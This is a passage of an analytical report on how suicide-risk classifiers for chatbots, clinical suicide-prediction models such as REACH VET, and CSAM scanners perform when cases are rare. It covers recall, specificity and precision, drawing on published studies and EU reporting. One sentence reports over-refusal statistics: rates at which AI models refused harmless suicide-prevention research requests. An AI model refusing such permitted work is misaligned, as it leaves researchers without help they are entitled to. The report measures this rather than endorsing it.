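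The filter first decides whether a message shows any crisis, then which kind. For suicide, the two steps together found 119 of 126 cases, a recall of 94.4%, and raised 17 false alarms among the other 1,674 messages, a specificity of 99.0%. Precision was 87.5%. But 7% of the test messages were suicide cases, about 140 times the 0.05% that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT messages. At 0.05%, the same error rates give a precision of about 4%. If the filter scored users instead, with the same error rates, and 0.15% of them were cases, precision would be about 12%.

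Another table in this paper gives a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide, but these figures describe only the second step, which Nelson and colleagues tested on the 898 messages that the first step had already flagged. About one in seven of those messages was a suicide case. Anyone who mistakenly combined this recall and specificity with a base rate of 0.15% would calculate a precision of 6%, half the result for the whole filter.

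Even the whole filter's specificity may not carry over to real traffic. The first step wrongly flagged only seven of the ordinary health messages, so at least ten of the 17 false alarms for suicide must have been messages about some other crisis. Such messages are much rarer in real use than in this test, which suggests that the filter's specificity could be higher than 99.0%. However, the harmless messages were easy to classify. A question about a bill is hard to mistake for a suicidal message, and the test's harmless half had no category for messages from novelists, researchers or worried friends. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk directly. The two clinicians who labeled the data reached a kappa of 0.99, compared with 0.59 for the trainees who labeled users' messages in Lyu and colleagues' study, which also suggests that the messages in this test were clear-cut.

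Nelson and colleagues also ran the filter on 794 messages from a public safety dataset released by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Recall for any crisis was 98%, compared with 99% on Verily's own messages, but specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. They then projected precision at lower base rates. If one message in 200 were a crisis, precision would be 38% with the error rates from Verily's data and 3.4% with those from NVIDIA's. They concluded that people would have to check the flags.

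Their comparison with OpenAI's moderation tool shows that a detector can miss more crises and still have better precision. On Verily's messages, the tool missed more than half of the crises but raised only one false alarm, so its projected precision was 68%, against 38% for the filter that missed almost none. The 68% is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 900 messages. The plausible range ran from 30% to 95%, and the tool's advantage disappeared on NVIDIA's messages.

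Specificity depends heavily on which harmless messages a test contains. The system in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) flagged 90% of posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, but also about 23% of posts from communities for people with conditions such as depression and anxiety. The team attributes this to its labels, which marked every post in those communities as safe, even distressing ones. An operator would have the same problem with users who are miserable but not suicidal.

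A test can also overstate recall. The AI institute Mila built an open-source suicide classifier with ROOST, a group that develops free safety tools. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the classifier's F1 score, an average of precision and recall, was 0.99 out of 1 on 1,200 synthetic examples. On a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded messages, its recall was about 0.89.

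Researchers have good reason to balance their test sets. *Text Psychometrics*, which used conversations from the counseling service Crisis Text Line, balanced its test data so that scores would reflect how well a model tells two groups apart, not how common each group is. It tested performance at realistic proportions separately. A vendor can mislead operators by quoting precision from a balanced test as though it described live traffic. An operator should ask for recall and specificity measured on messages like those its own users send, and calculate the precision itself.

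### Accuracy, ROC curves and precision-recall curves

False alarms barely affect some common summary scores. Most researchers know to avoid plain accuracy, because a program that never flags anybody can score well on it. Many report the area under the ROC curve instead.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so a given classifier's curve looks the same whether half of all messages are cases or one in 2,000 is. But the base rate strongly affects how many of the flags are wrong.

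In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for mental health chatbots and compared them with general safety tools. Their test contained 1,134 messages that psychologists wrote while playing patients. Other psychologists judged 3.7% of the messages unsafe, meaning they showed a risk of self-harm or harm to others. The table shows three of the classifiers with their thresholds set to catch 95% of the unsafe messages. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates using Bayes' rule.

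| Classifier | ROC area | Safe messages flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at a base rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 5.4% | 40% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 8.8% | 29% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 13.3% | 22% | 0.4% |

At ChatGPT's estimated base rate, fewer than one flag in 100 would be right even with an area of 0.982. The last classifier raises about two and a half times as many false alarms as the first, although all three areas are almost identical. The final column is probably too pessimistic for a general assistant, because every safe message in this test came from a therapy conversation, and requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas would be easier to recognize as safe.

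A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, showing how much precision the operator loses by catching more cases. For MindGuard 8B, raising recall from 90% to 95% lowers precision from 53% to 40% at the test's own base rate, and from 1.4% to 0.9% at a base rate of 0.05%. Because the whole curve shifts with the base rate, a curve from a balanced test is misleading when real cases are much rarer.

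Statisticians disagree about how far to trust the *area* under this second curve. Many machine-learning papers call it the better score whenever cases are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that it is not better in general, and found that papers often repeat the claim without a citation. It also found that the score can favor improvements for groups in which cases are more common. If teenagers disclosed suicidal thoughts more often than pensioners, a developer optimizing for this score could end up with a classifier that improved mainly for teenagers.

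*Resolving power* (2023) adds that the area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to thresholds with few false alarms, which suits rare conditions, but that the curve is imprecise when drawn from few cases. Only about 42 messages in the MindGuard test were unsafe, so one more miss would lower recall by more than two percentage points.

These objections concern which single number to use for ranking models. An operator will run one classifier at one threshold, so it needs to know the recall and precision at that threshold and at its own base rate, and neither area provides them.

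### Checking every message

The more messages a person sends to a chatbot, the more likely the classifier is to flag at least one wrongly. Suppose it checks each message separately with a specificity of 99.9%, and its errors are independent. The chance that none of a harmless user's 100 messages is flagged is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so 9.5% of harmless users would get at least one wrong flag. At 99% specificity, 63% would.

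Real errors are not independent, because the same person or conversation can produce many of them. A novelist whose character is suicidal will set off the classifier chapter after chapter, and Anthropic designed its classifier to flag fiction centered on suicide. Someone who habitually jokes about dying can also be flagged repeatedly. A system that rereads the earlier conversation with each new message can repeat its first error. OpenAI's safety summaries could carry an error into later conversations, although the company keeps them for a limited time and found them generally accurate.

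When errors cluster like this, the number of wrong flags stays the same but fewer people receive them. In the example, the 99,850 harmless users would receive about 10,000 wrong flags over 100 messages each. If errors were independent, about 9,500 people would receive them, and fewer than 2% of flagged users would be cases even if the classifier found all 150 cases. At the other extreme, 100 people would be wrongly flagged on every message they sent, and 60% of flagged users would be cases if the classifier again found all 150. An operator therefore has to count the users it wrongly flags, because it can't work out that number from the error rate per message alone.

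Repeated checks also have a benefit, because the classifier may recognize someone in danger at the third message after missing the first two. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. It tested a classifier with a second model that rechecks its flags, on 400 synthetic conversations labeled by psychologists. Recall rose from 57% for single turns to 92% for whole conversations, while specificity fell from 96% to 85%.

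The conversations in the study averaged about 14 turns. Even if only half of those were the user's, independent errors would have lowered specificity to about 75%. The actual specificity was higher, perhaps partly because errors clustered in the same conversations and partly because some wrongly flagged turns may have belonged to conversations that were unsafe anyway.

### Will better models solve the problem?

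Bayes' rule allows for a classifier that is good enough, and language models are improving quickly. This table shows the specificity that a classifier with 95% recall would need, calculated from the same formula.

| Base rate | For half of flags to be right | For 90% of flags to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | 99.86% | 99.984% |
| 0.07% of weekly users | 99.93% | 99.993% |
| 0.05% of messages | 99.95% | 99.995% |

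For half of its flags for suicidal planning or intent to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 142 of the 99,850 harmless users. For 90% to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 16. At 99% specificity it would wrongly flag about 1,000, so it would have to cut false alarms to a seventh of that number to meet the first target and to about a sixtieth to meet the second.

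There is some evidence that error rates this low are possible. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models and one older model, they refused between 0% and 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. A harm classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.075% and a recall of 95% would have a precision of about 66% at the 0.15% base rate. However, refusing a request is different from flagging a user, and Anthropic wrote those requests for the test.

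Newer systems do not necessarily have higher specificity. Areias and colleagues' system, published nine months after Verily's, used a reasoning model to recheck its flags but still wrongly flagged 15% of safe conversations. The two tests are too different to show which system is better. Precision in the newer test was as high as 92% because about two-thirds of the conversations were unsafe. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 1%.

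The same system did much better on self-harm alone, where it raised no false alarms. But only a conversation without a risk of self-harm can produce one, and judging by the mix in the study's full set of conversations, only about 250 of the 400 were of that kind. Under the rule of three, a standard rule of thumb, an error that never occurs in *n* trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3 divided by *n*. For 250 conversations that is 1.2%, which would mean a precision of about 10% at the 0.15% base rate.

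By the same rule, to show that half of its flags were right, an operator would need to test its classifier on about 2,100 harmless users without a single false alarm. To show that 90% were right, it would need about 19,000. Those users would have to resemble its real ones, including novelists, and reviewers would have to label them almost without error. An operator could therefore have a good enough classifier well before it could prove this to a regulator.

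Some errors will remain however good the model is, because some messages don't contain enough information to classify them correctly. If 1,000 people type "I can't do this anymore" and 20 of them are thinking of suicide, a classifier that sees only those words can either flag everyone, at a precision of 2%, or flag no one. A chatbot can get more information by asking the person what they mean.

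## What suicide-risk screening in medicine has shown

Doctors have been asking patients about suicide and scoring their answers for about 50 years. More recently, researchers have trained models to estimate the risk from health records. Unlike chatbot operators, both groups can often find out who later harmed themselves or died, so medicine has the best long-run evidence on flagging people for a rare mental-health risk.

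### How well health records predict suicide

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of hospital-treated self-harm. It excluded studies that predicted suicidal thoughts. Thirty-six of the studies were cohort studies, which used records from a whole group of patients. The other 17 were case-control studies, in which researchers pick some people who had the outcome and some who did not.

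| Outcome predicted | Design | ROC area | Recall | Specificity | Base rate used | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 2.1% | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 2.1% | 16% |
| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 1.6% | 9% |

In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and at least five out of six flags were wrong. A low score reduced a patient's estimated chance of suicide only from 0.7% to about 0.4%. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

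These models do much worse than the classifier in the example of 100,000 users, which had a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Most of the gap probably comes from having to predict what a patient would do rather than recognize what a person had said.

### Likelihood ratios

In that example, a flag multiplied the odds that a user was a case by 95, which was the recall divided by the false-alarm rate. Doctors call this multiplier the *positive likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that a flag carries no information, and 10 is a common minimum for a clinically useful test. The *negative likelihood ratio* is the multiplier for people who are not flagged. It is the share of cases missed divided by the specificity, and the closer it is to zero, the more a negative result lowers the odds. In the combined results, the positive ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9 and the negative ratios from 0.2 to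 0.6.

Spittal and colleagues then calculated the precision of a hypothetical model with a positive ratio of 10 in several populations. This table shows the calculation for three of them, using the share of people in each who have the outcome within a year.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
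| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 2 to 98 | 20 to 98 | 17% |
| More self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 16 to 84 | 160 to 84 | 66% |

The last two rows describe the same kind of patient. Precision rises from 17% to 66% only because the definition of a case changes from suicide to self-harm, which is far more common.

Precision also depends on the period a prediction covers. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks, when staff most need a prediction. Even a model with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a precision of 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks. At the 0.15% base rate that OpenAI estimates for weekly users, a likelihood ratio of 10 would give a precision of 1.5%.

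### Why case-control studies inflate precision

In a case-control study, the researchers choose what share of participants are cases, often about half. This inflates precision, just as a balanced test set does. Spittal and colleagues include one such study, by Cansel and others in Turkey, which compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Of its 218 participants, 45% had attempted suicide. Recall was 78%, specificity 88% and precision 84%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 2.1%, precision would be about 12%.

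A reader can correct that kind of inflation with Bayes' rule, as Spittal and colleagues did. An easy comparison group is harder to correct for, because it can inflate recall and specificity themselves. Healthy volunteers differ from people who have just attempted suicide in many ways that depressed patients don't, much as questions about insurance bills differ from suicidal messages in the test of Verily's filter. Easy comparison groups may be why the combined ROC area for self-harm was 0.93 in case-control studies but only 0.80 in cohort studies.

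Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. Researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of patients, and every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. Some models used information recorded right up to a patient's suicide attempt, so clinics could not use them, because clinicians don't know in advance when an attempt will happen.

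Researchers checked the *calibration* of only 15 models when developing them. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the patients it gives a 5% risk go on to have the outcome. For a quarter of the models, researchers artificially balanced the data to include a larger share of cases, which makes a model overestimate everyone's risk unless someone corrects it afterwards. They corrected only one of these models.

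Even so, Seyedsalehi and colleagues reject "blanket criticisms" of these models. When researchers did test models on new patients, the models typically ranked them about as well as models in other areas of medicine do, and five performed well on both ranking and calibration. The calibration rating is a little generous for two of the five, which predict suicide deaths after a medical visit. They overestimated the risk by a factor of two to four among the highest-scoring 0.5% of visits, where a prevention program would look first.

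Neither team is neutral. Fazel, senior author on the favorable review, helped develop OxMIS, one of the five models. Carter, senior author on the critical review, was lead author on an Australian and New Zealand self-harm guideline, which Spittal and colleagues cite among those that advise against allocating treatment by risk category.

### REACH VET

The US Veterans Health Administration, the health system of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has used a suicide prediction model nationally since 2017. Its program, REACH VET, uses health records to score about six million patients every month. The original model used 61 variables, including diagnoses, medication, earlier suicide attempts and recent hospital care. At each facility, the program selects the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, or about 6,000 people nationally.

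A coordinator at the facility sees these patients on a dashboard and notifies their clinicians. Each clinician reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and may offer changes such as more frequent contact or a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do in a crisis. In GovExec's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025), a VA official said that a person either contacts the veteran or first reviews the information and decides whether to make contact.

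Reliable outreach to flagged patients took time to establish. According to McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, clinicians tried to contact 43% of these patients in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021. By then, 89% of attempts succeeded.

The main evaluation is *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). The VA had not assigned patients at random. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because the model flags patients after an unusually bad period, and many of them would have improved anyway.

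The team therefore made three comparisons. It measured how much flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after it, then subtracted the change among patients who scored just below the cutoff. It then subtracted the same difference, calculated for similar patients in 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. For new safety plans and deaths, which it measured only after the flag, it made two comparisons.

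| Outcome over six months | Difference linked to the program |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per patient |
| Share of appointments missed | 1 percentage point lower |
| Patients with a new safety plan | 8 percentage points more |
| Psychiatric admissions | 0.08 fewer per patient |
| Days with an emergency visit | 0.03 fewer per patient |
| Patients with a recorded suicide attempt | 5 percentage points fewer |
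| Suicide deaths | No significant difference |

The fall in suicide attempts is the most important benefit, but its size is uncertain. It was two percentage points before the team adjusted for age and sex, and five afterwards. Even before the flags, attempts were following slightly different trends in the groups. Clinicians were also watching flagged patients more closely, so they may have recorded attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of the benefit.

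The finding on deaths also does not rule out that REACH VET prevented some suicides, though nobody has been able to show that it did. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for up to two years and again found no significant difference. The two-year result was compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in the suicide rate to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues estimated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

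The original model's accuracy suggests why any effect on deaths would be small. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month the model flagged 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide in the next 30 days, a precision of 0.05%. About 98% of all suicides were among patients it had not flagged, so even if outreach had saved every flagged patient who died, suicides in those 30 days would have fallen by only 2%.

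Patients flagged by the model behind those figures died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients. But the list had room for about 6,300 people, and only about 180 VA patients died by suicide each month, so even a perfect model would have had a precision of no more than 2.8%. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, precision rose to 5.2%, and the share of cases missed fell to 86%.

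Attempts to improve the model have had mixed results. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) retrained the model to predict attempts or deaths among veterans involved with the criminal legal system, who have an unusually high suicide rate. Its precision was 12.4%, compared with 11.7% for a version trained on all patients, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding four predictors that clinicians had suggested, including family discord and severe pain, did not help.

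The VA switched to a new version in June 2025. It uses 650 predictors and finds more of the cases than the old one, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The evaluations of patient outcomes all concern the old version.

### Does low precision make a tool useless?

Spittal and colleagues conclude that prediction models are too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets intensive treatment. They find that the models meet one of 12 standard principles for a screening program and partly meet another. If a hospital reserved its most expensive care for patients with high scores, most of that care would go to people who would not have harmed themselves, and more than half of those who would have harmed themselves would not receive it. They recommend that hospitals instead assess the needs of everyone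 they treat for self-harm and offer all of them follow-up care.

A year earlier, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had defended such models against similar criticism. They argue that precision will always be low for an outcome as rare as suicide, so low precision alone does not make a model useless. Its usefulness depends on what happens after a flag. A wrong flag may do little harm, and the follow-up may have other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths. They cite an economic analysis in which a phone call and a safety plan were worth their cost even at a precision below 1%. They also want models to give each patient's probability instead of labelling people high or low risk, so that clinicians can use a different threshold for each treatment.

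Seyedsalehi and Fazel have the better argument on precision. Spittal and colleagues name two combinations of base rate and likelihood ratio that would make a model clinically useful, and both give a precision of just under 80%. They don't connect that figure to any particular treatment. Requiring that much precision might be sensible before admitting someone to a psychiatric hospital, which can itself be harmful, but it would also rule out a phone call to a patient whose risk is 20 times the average.

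The criticism about misses is harder to answer. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, so the rarity of suicide doesn't justify a recall of 45%. A clinic can find more cases by lowering the threshold, but it will then flag many more people. How much the misses matter depends on what happens to patients who are not flagged. A low score is dangerous if it leads a clinician to offer less care. VA patients who seem suicidal should receive the usual care whether or not REACH VET flags them, so those it misses lose only the additional outreach.

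Seyedsalehi and Fazel acknowledge that their defense also depends on effective follow-up. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured how using a suicide prediction model affects patients. The 2021 evaluation of REACH VET comes close. It supports part of their defense, because recorded attempts fell even though about 95% of the flags were wrong by the broader measure of attempts or deaths. It does not support the claim that such a model can reduce suicide deaths.

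### Asking patients directly

Clinicians can also ask patients whether they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, which is the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. VA patients who said yes had a higher risk of suicide, but McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative. Some of these patients may have hidden their thoughts, and others may have become suicidal later.

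The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an expert panel whose grades determine which preventive services most American insurers must cover without a copay. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) recommends screening all adults for depression but finds too little evidence to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk. *Screening for depression and suicide risk in children and adolescents* reaches the same conclusion about suicide-risk screening for younger patients.

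The task force's position on screening adults still appears to be current. *American Family Physician* reprinted it in March 2026 as *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026). In November, the task force discussed recommendations for the first time since March 2025. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) lists three that it discussed, none on suicide screening.

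Part of the problem is that treatment may not help the patients whom screening identifies. The task force found that suicide prevention treatments had generally worked no better than usual care in studies. In one large trial, patients offered training in skills from dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions, had a higher risk of self-harm. Wrongly flagging patients could also lead to unnecessary treatment, anxiety and stigma. Spittal and colleagues are more hopeful about patients whom hospitals have already treated for self-harm, and cite evidence that talking therapies, brief follow-up contact and safety planning can reduce repeat episodes.

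The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, calls for behavioral health services to screen all patients over 12 for suicidal thoughts, according to Spittal and colleagues. This conflicts less with the task force's position than it seems to, because the task force's position covers people with no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognized signs of suicide risk, while the Joint Commission's covers people already receiving behavioral health care, among whom suicidal thoughts are much more common.

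The task force's doubts about screening are a poor argument against responding to someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die, because that person has shown a sign of suicide risk. The task force also tells clinicians to listen to patients' concerns and make sure that people who need help get it. Its doubts apply more directly to a classifier that looks for risk among users who have disclosed nothing.

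### From clinics to chatbots

A chatbot has access to evidence that health records often lack. The VA study *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* found that only a few of the factors clinicians record in a structured risk assessment were associated with later suicide, particularly suicidal thoughts, access to a firearm and preparations for an attempt. Users may tell a chatbot about all three, and a classifier can process the message within seconds, while REACH VET runs once a month. In Verily's own test, which was an easy one, its filter had a positive likelihood ratio of about 93 for suicidal messages, compared with 6.5 to 9.9 for predictions from health records.

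That advantage applies to recognizing what people say. If chatbot users resemble VA patients answering the PHQ-9, a classifier could find every suicidal statement and still miss most of the people who later die by suicide. Users might be more open with a chatbot than with a doctor, but the VA's figures can't show whether they are.

A flagged veteran gets a call from a clinician who can read their records, change their treatment and call again, while a flagged chatbot user may get only a hotline number. The fall in attempts under REACH VET is therefore weak evidence that crisis referrals work. The veteran has also sought care from the organization that calls, and a patient can decline to answer a screening question. Someone using a chatbot for help with a cover letter has not asked for a mental health assessment and may not know that a classifier is scanning the conversation.

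REACH VET limits its workload by selecting a fixed share of patients. An operator under the state laws could not safely do the same. In the example of 100,000 users, 150 are cases but the top 0.1% is only 100 people, so at least 50 cases would get no response even if the classifier ranked everyone perfectly.

Operators will also find it much harder to learn from the cases they miss. McCarthy notes that VA facilities report only about one in three suicides among the system's patients, and the evaluations had to use national death records to find the rest. To do the same, a chatbot company would need to know who its users are and match them to those records. ChatGPT has several hundred times as many users as the 1.4 million people Dent and colleagues would need to detect a 10% difference in suicides, but OpenAI usually cannot tell which of its users have died.

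## What automated scanning of messages and files has shown

Technology companies run classifiers over the private messages and files of the general public, mainly to find images and videos of children being abused, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Microsoft alone checked 11.7 billion files worldwide in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). EU law requires companies that scan messages under its rules to report their errors, so CSAM scanning provides rare public evidence of how detection works on a very large scale.

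### Known files, new files and conversations

The simplest kind of scanning looks for files that somebody has already identified. Once an analyst confirms that an image shows abuse, software computes a short numerical fingerprint of it, called a hash, and adds the hash to a list. The scanner computes the hash of each file that passes through a service and checks it against the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that collects companies' reports, has shared more than nine million hashes, according to Wilde's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026).

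A new image has no hash on the list, so a classifier has to assess its content. Grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them, is even harder to detect because the evidence is spread over a conversation. The software rates the conversation on several characteristics, estimates the probability of grooming, and flags the conversation if that probability is above a threshold. Detecting suicidal thoughts in a user's messages to a chatbot is much closer to detecting grooming than to matching hashes, since there is no list of known suicidal messages to check against.

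The two methods have very different error rates. For PhotoDNA, a widely used matching tool, the European Commission cites an estimate of no more than one false match in 50 billion, from 2019 testimony to Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop the tool. Wilde points out that independent researchers cannot check such figures because they have no access to the real database. For new material, the Commission cites the software maker Thorn, whose classifier can be set to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate".

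That last step is a mistake, because precision depends on the base rate. Microsoft identified about 32,000 of its 11.7 billion files as CSAM, or one in 366,000. A false-alarm rate of one in 50 billion would produce less than one false alarm across all those files. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 11.7 million, and fewer than 0.3% of the flags would be correct. A classifier with that 0.1% rate could reach 99% precision only if at least 9% of the files were CSAM. That might be true of files that other users have reported, but 9% is tens of thousands of times the share Microsoft found.

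### The error figures that companies reported

Five companies reported to the Commission for 2023 and 2024. The table gives their error figures and what each company counted.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Files restored after an appeal, as a share of all files Meta acted on |
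| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new CSAM or grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | Microsoft called its data insufficient |

The figures from Google and Yubo are the share of flags that were wrong (100% minus precision). Calculating the false-alarm rate from them also requires the number of messages the software scanned.

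Google's figures cover only hash matching, yet reviewers rejected about one match in 88 in 2023. This is compatible with the estimate for PhotoDNA because that estimate is of how often two unrelated images match by accident. If an analyst added a harmless image to the list by mistake, the scanner will correctly match every copy of it. Reviewers may also disagree with the analyst about what an image shows.

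Meta's figure counts an error only if the user appealed and won. Users appealed against about 7% of Meta's actions in 2023, and Meta reversed nearly 5% of those. Some people with a good case presumably never appealed because they didn't know how or didn't want to discuss such an accusation with anybody. The European Commission acknowledged in its earlier report on 2021 and 2022, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), that reversals on appeal do not necessarily match the statistical definition of false positives.

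LinkedIn's figures in that earlier report show how much the error rate depends on the method used to calculate it. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0% for the second half of 2021 because nobody had appealed. During that period, its staff reviewed 75 files from the EU as potential CSAM and confirmed 31. Google's method would have given an error rate of 59%. Of the 31 confirmed files, 25 were new material, which is harder to detect than known material.

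Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, is the best comparison for a chatbot operator, since most of its confirmed cases involved grooming. Yubo's precision of 87% is much higher than the earlier calculations for ChatGPT would suggest, most likely because the base rate is higher on an app where young people meet strangers. The figure also depends on the moderators' judgment, since a flag counts as correct if they acted on it, even mistakenly.

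The European Commission complained in both reports that the data were incomplete and hard to compare. No company gave separate error rates for each technology. The Commission had introduced a standard form in November 2024, but the companies didn't use it, arguing that it had come too late. Government data had similar problems. Poland said it received 117 reports in 2023, while NCMEC counted 108,800 concerning Poland. Portugal supplied no figures for any year. The error tables also leave out abuse that scanners missed, so they would not show if a scanner missed most of the abuse on a service.

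The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether scanning was proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it was disproportionate. The lack of indications is weak evidence, because data this poor could easily fail to show them.

### What reached German police and prosecutors

NCMEC passes companies' reports to the police in the user's country, which in Germany means the federal police, the BKA. The BKA received 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. The government told parliament (Bundestag, 2025) that 89,336 reports were relevant in 2023, which is just under half of the 180,287 that Germany listed for the Commission.

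In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), the opposition legislator Donata Vogtschmidt describes the reports that were not criminally relevant as false reports. Some may well be classifier mistakes, but the police figure doesn't show how many. American companies report to an American organization, and the European Commission says reviewers in Europe reject some flagged material partly because US and European legal definitions differ. A scanner can correctly match an image on its list that is legal to possess in Germany.

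Not every relevant report led to an investigation. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said the agency had passed cases to state authorities 16,000 times. The Commission explains that police in EU countries often merge several reports about one suspect, and that some reports contain real CSAM but too little information to open a case, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 8% of the reports were correct.

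In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, specialist prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Wilde attributes the figure to Markus Hartmann, who heads the unit. Hackers had taken over accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post abuse material. The software correctly flagged the material, but the reports identified the account owners rather than the hackers. A prosecutor had to read each file before dropping it. The unit's 13 prosecutors for this work completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, or more than 1,100 each.

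These outcomes need different remedies, as the next table shows.

| What happened | Was the flag correct? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a family photo taken at a beach | No | A better classifier or a higher threshold |
| It matches an image that is legal in the user's country | Yes, according to the list | A list based on that country's law |
| It matches CSAM posted from a hijacked account | Yes, but the account's owner is innocent | Checking who controlled the account |
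| It matches CSAM, but the report identifies nobody | Yes | More information in the report |

A perfect classifier would eliminate only the first kind of error. Chatbot operators will face something like the third whenever people share an account. If a teenager describes suicidal thoughts while using a parent's login, the operator may contact the wrong person even if the classifier flags the message correctly.

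### The law in Europe

EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor private messages without users' consent. A temporary exception had allowed them to scan voluntarily for CSAM since 2021. The European Parliament voted against another extension in March 2026, and the exception lapsed on April 3. In July, the EU restored it until April 3, 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The restored exception does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

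The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically if the exception lapsed. Meister found that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 a day in June, compared with an average of about 560 in 2024, and that roughly half were still not criminally relevant. The BKA said it could not establish a concrete link between the lapse and the slight decline. Meister concludes that the exception was unnecessary.

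But this was a poor test of what happens without scanning, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning on other legal grounds. Voluntary detection did fall, however, during an earlier gap between January and August 2021, before the first exception applied. The European Commission attributes much of the rise in NCMEC's reports about the EU, from 556,000 in 2021 to 1.5 million in 2022, to that earlier fall in detection.

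Negotiations on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022 and critics call "Chat Control", have been harder. A negotiating session in late September 2026 settled the tasks of a new EU center on child sexual abuse but not the scanning of private messages (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). Negotiators discussed requiring companies to submit "search plans" describing the technology they would use and their safeguards against error.

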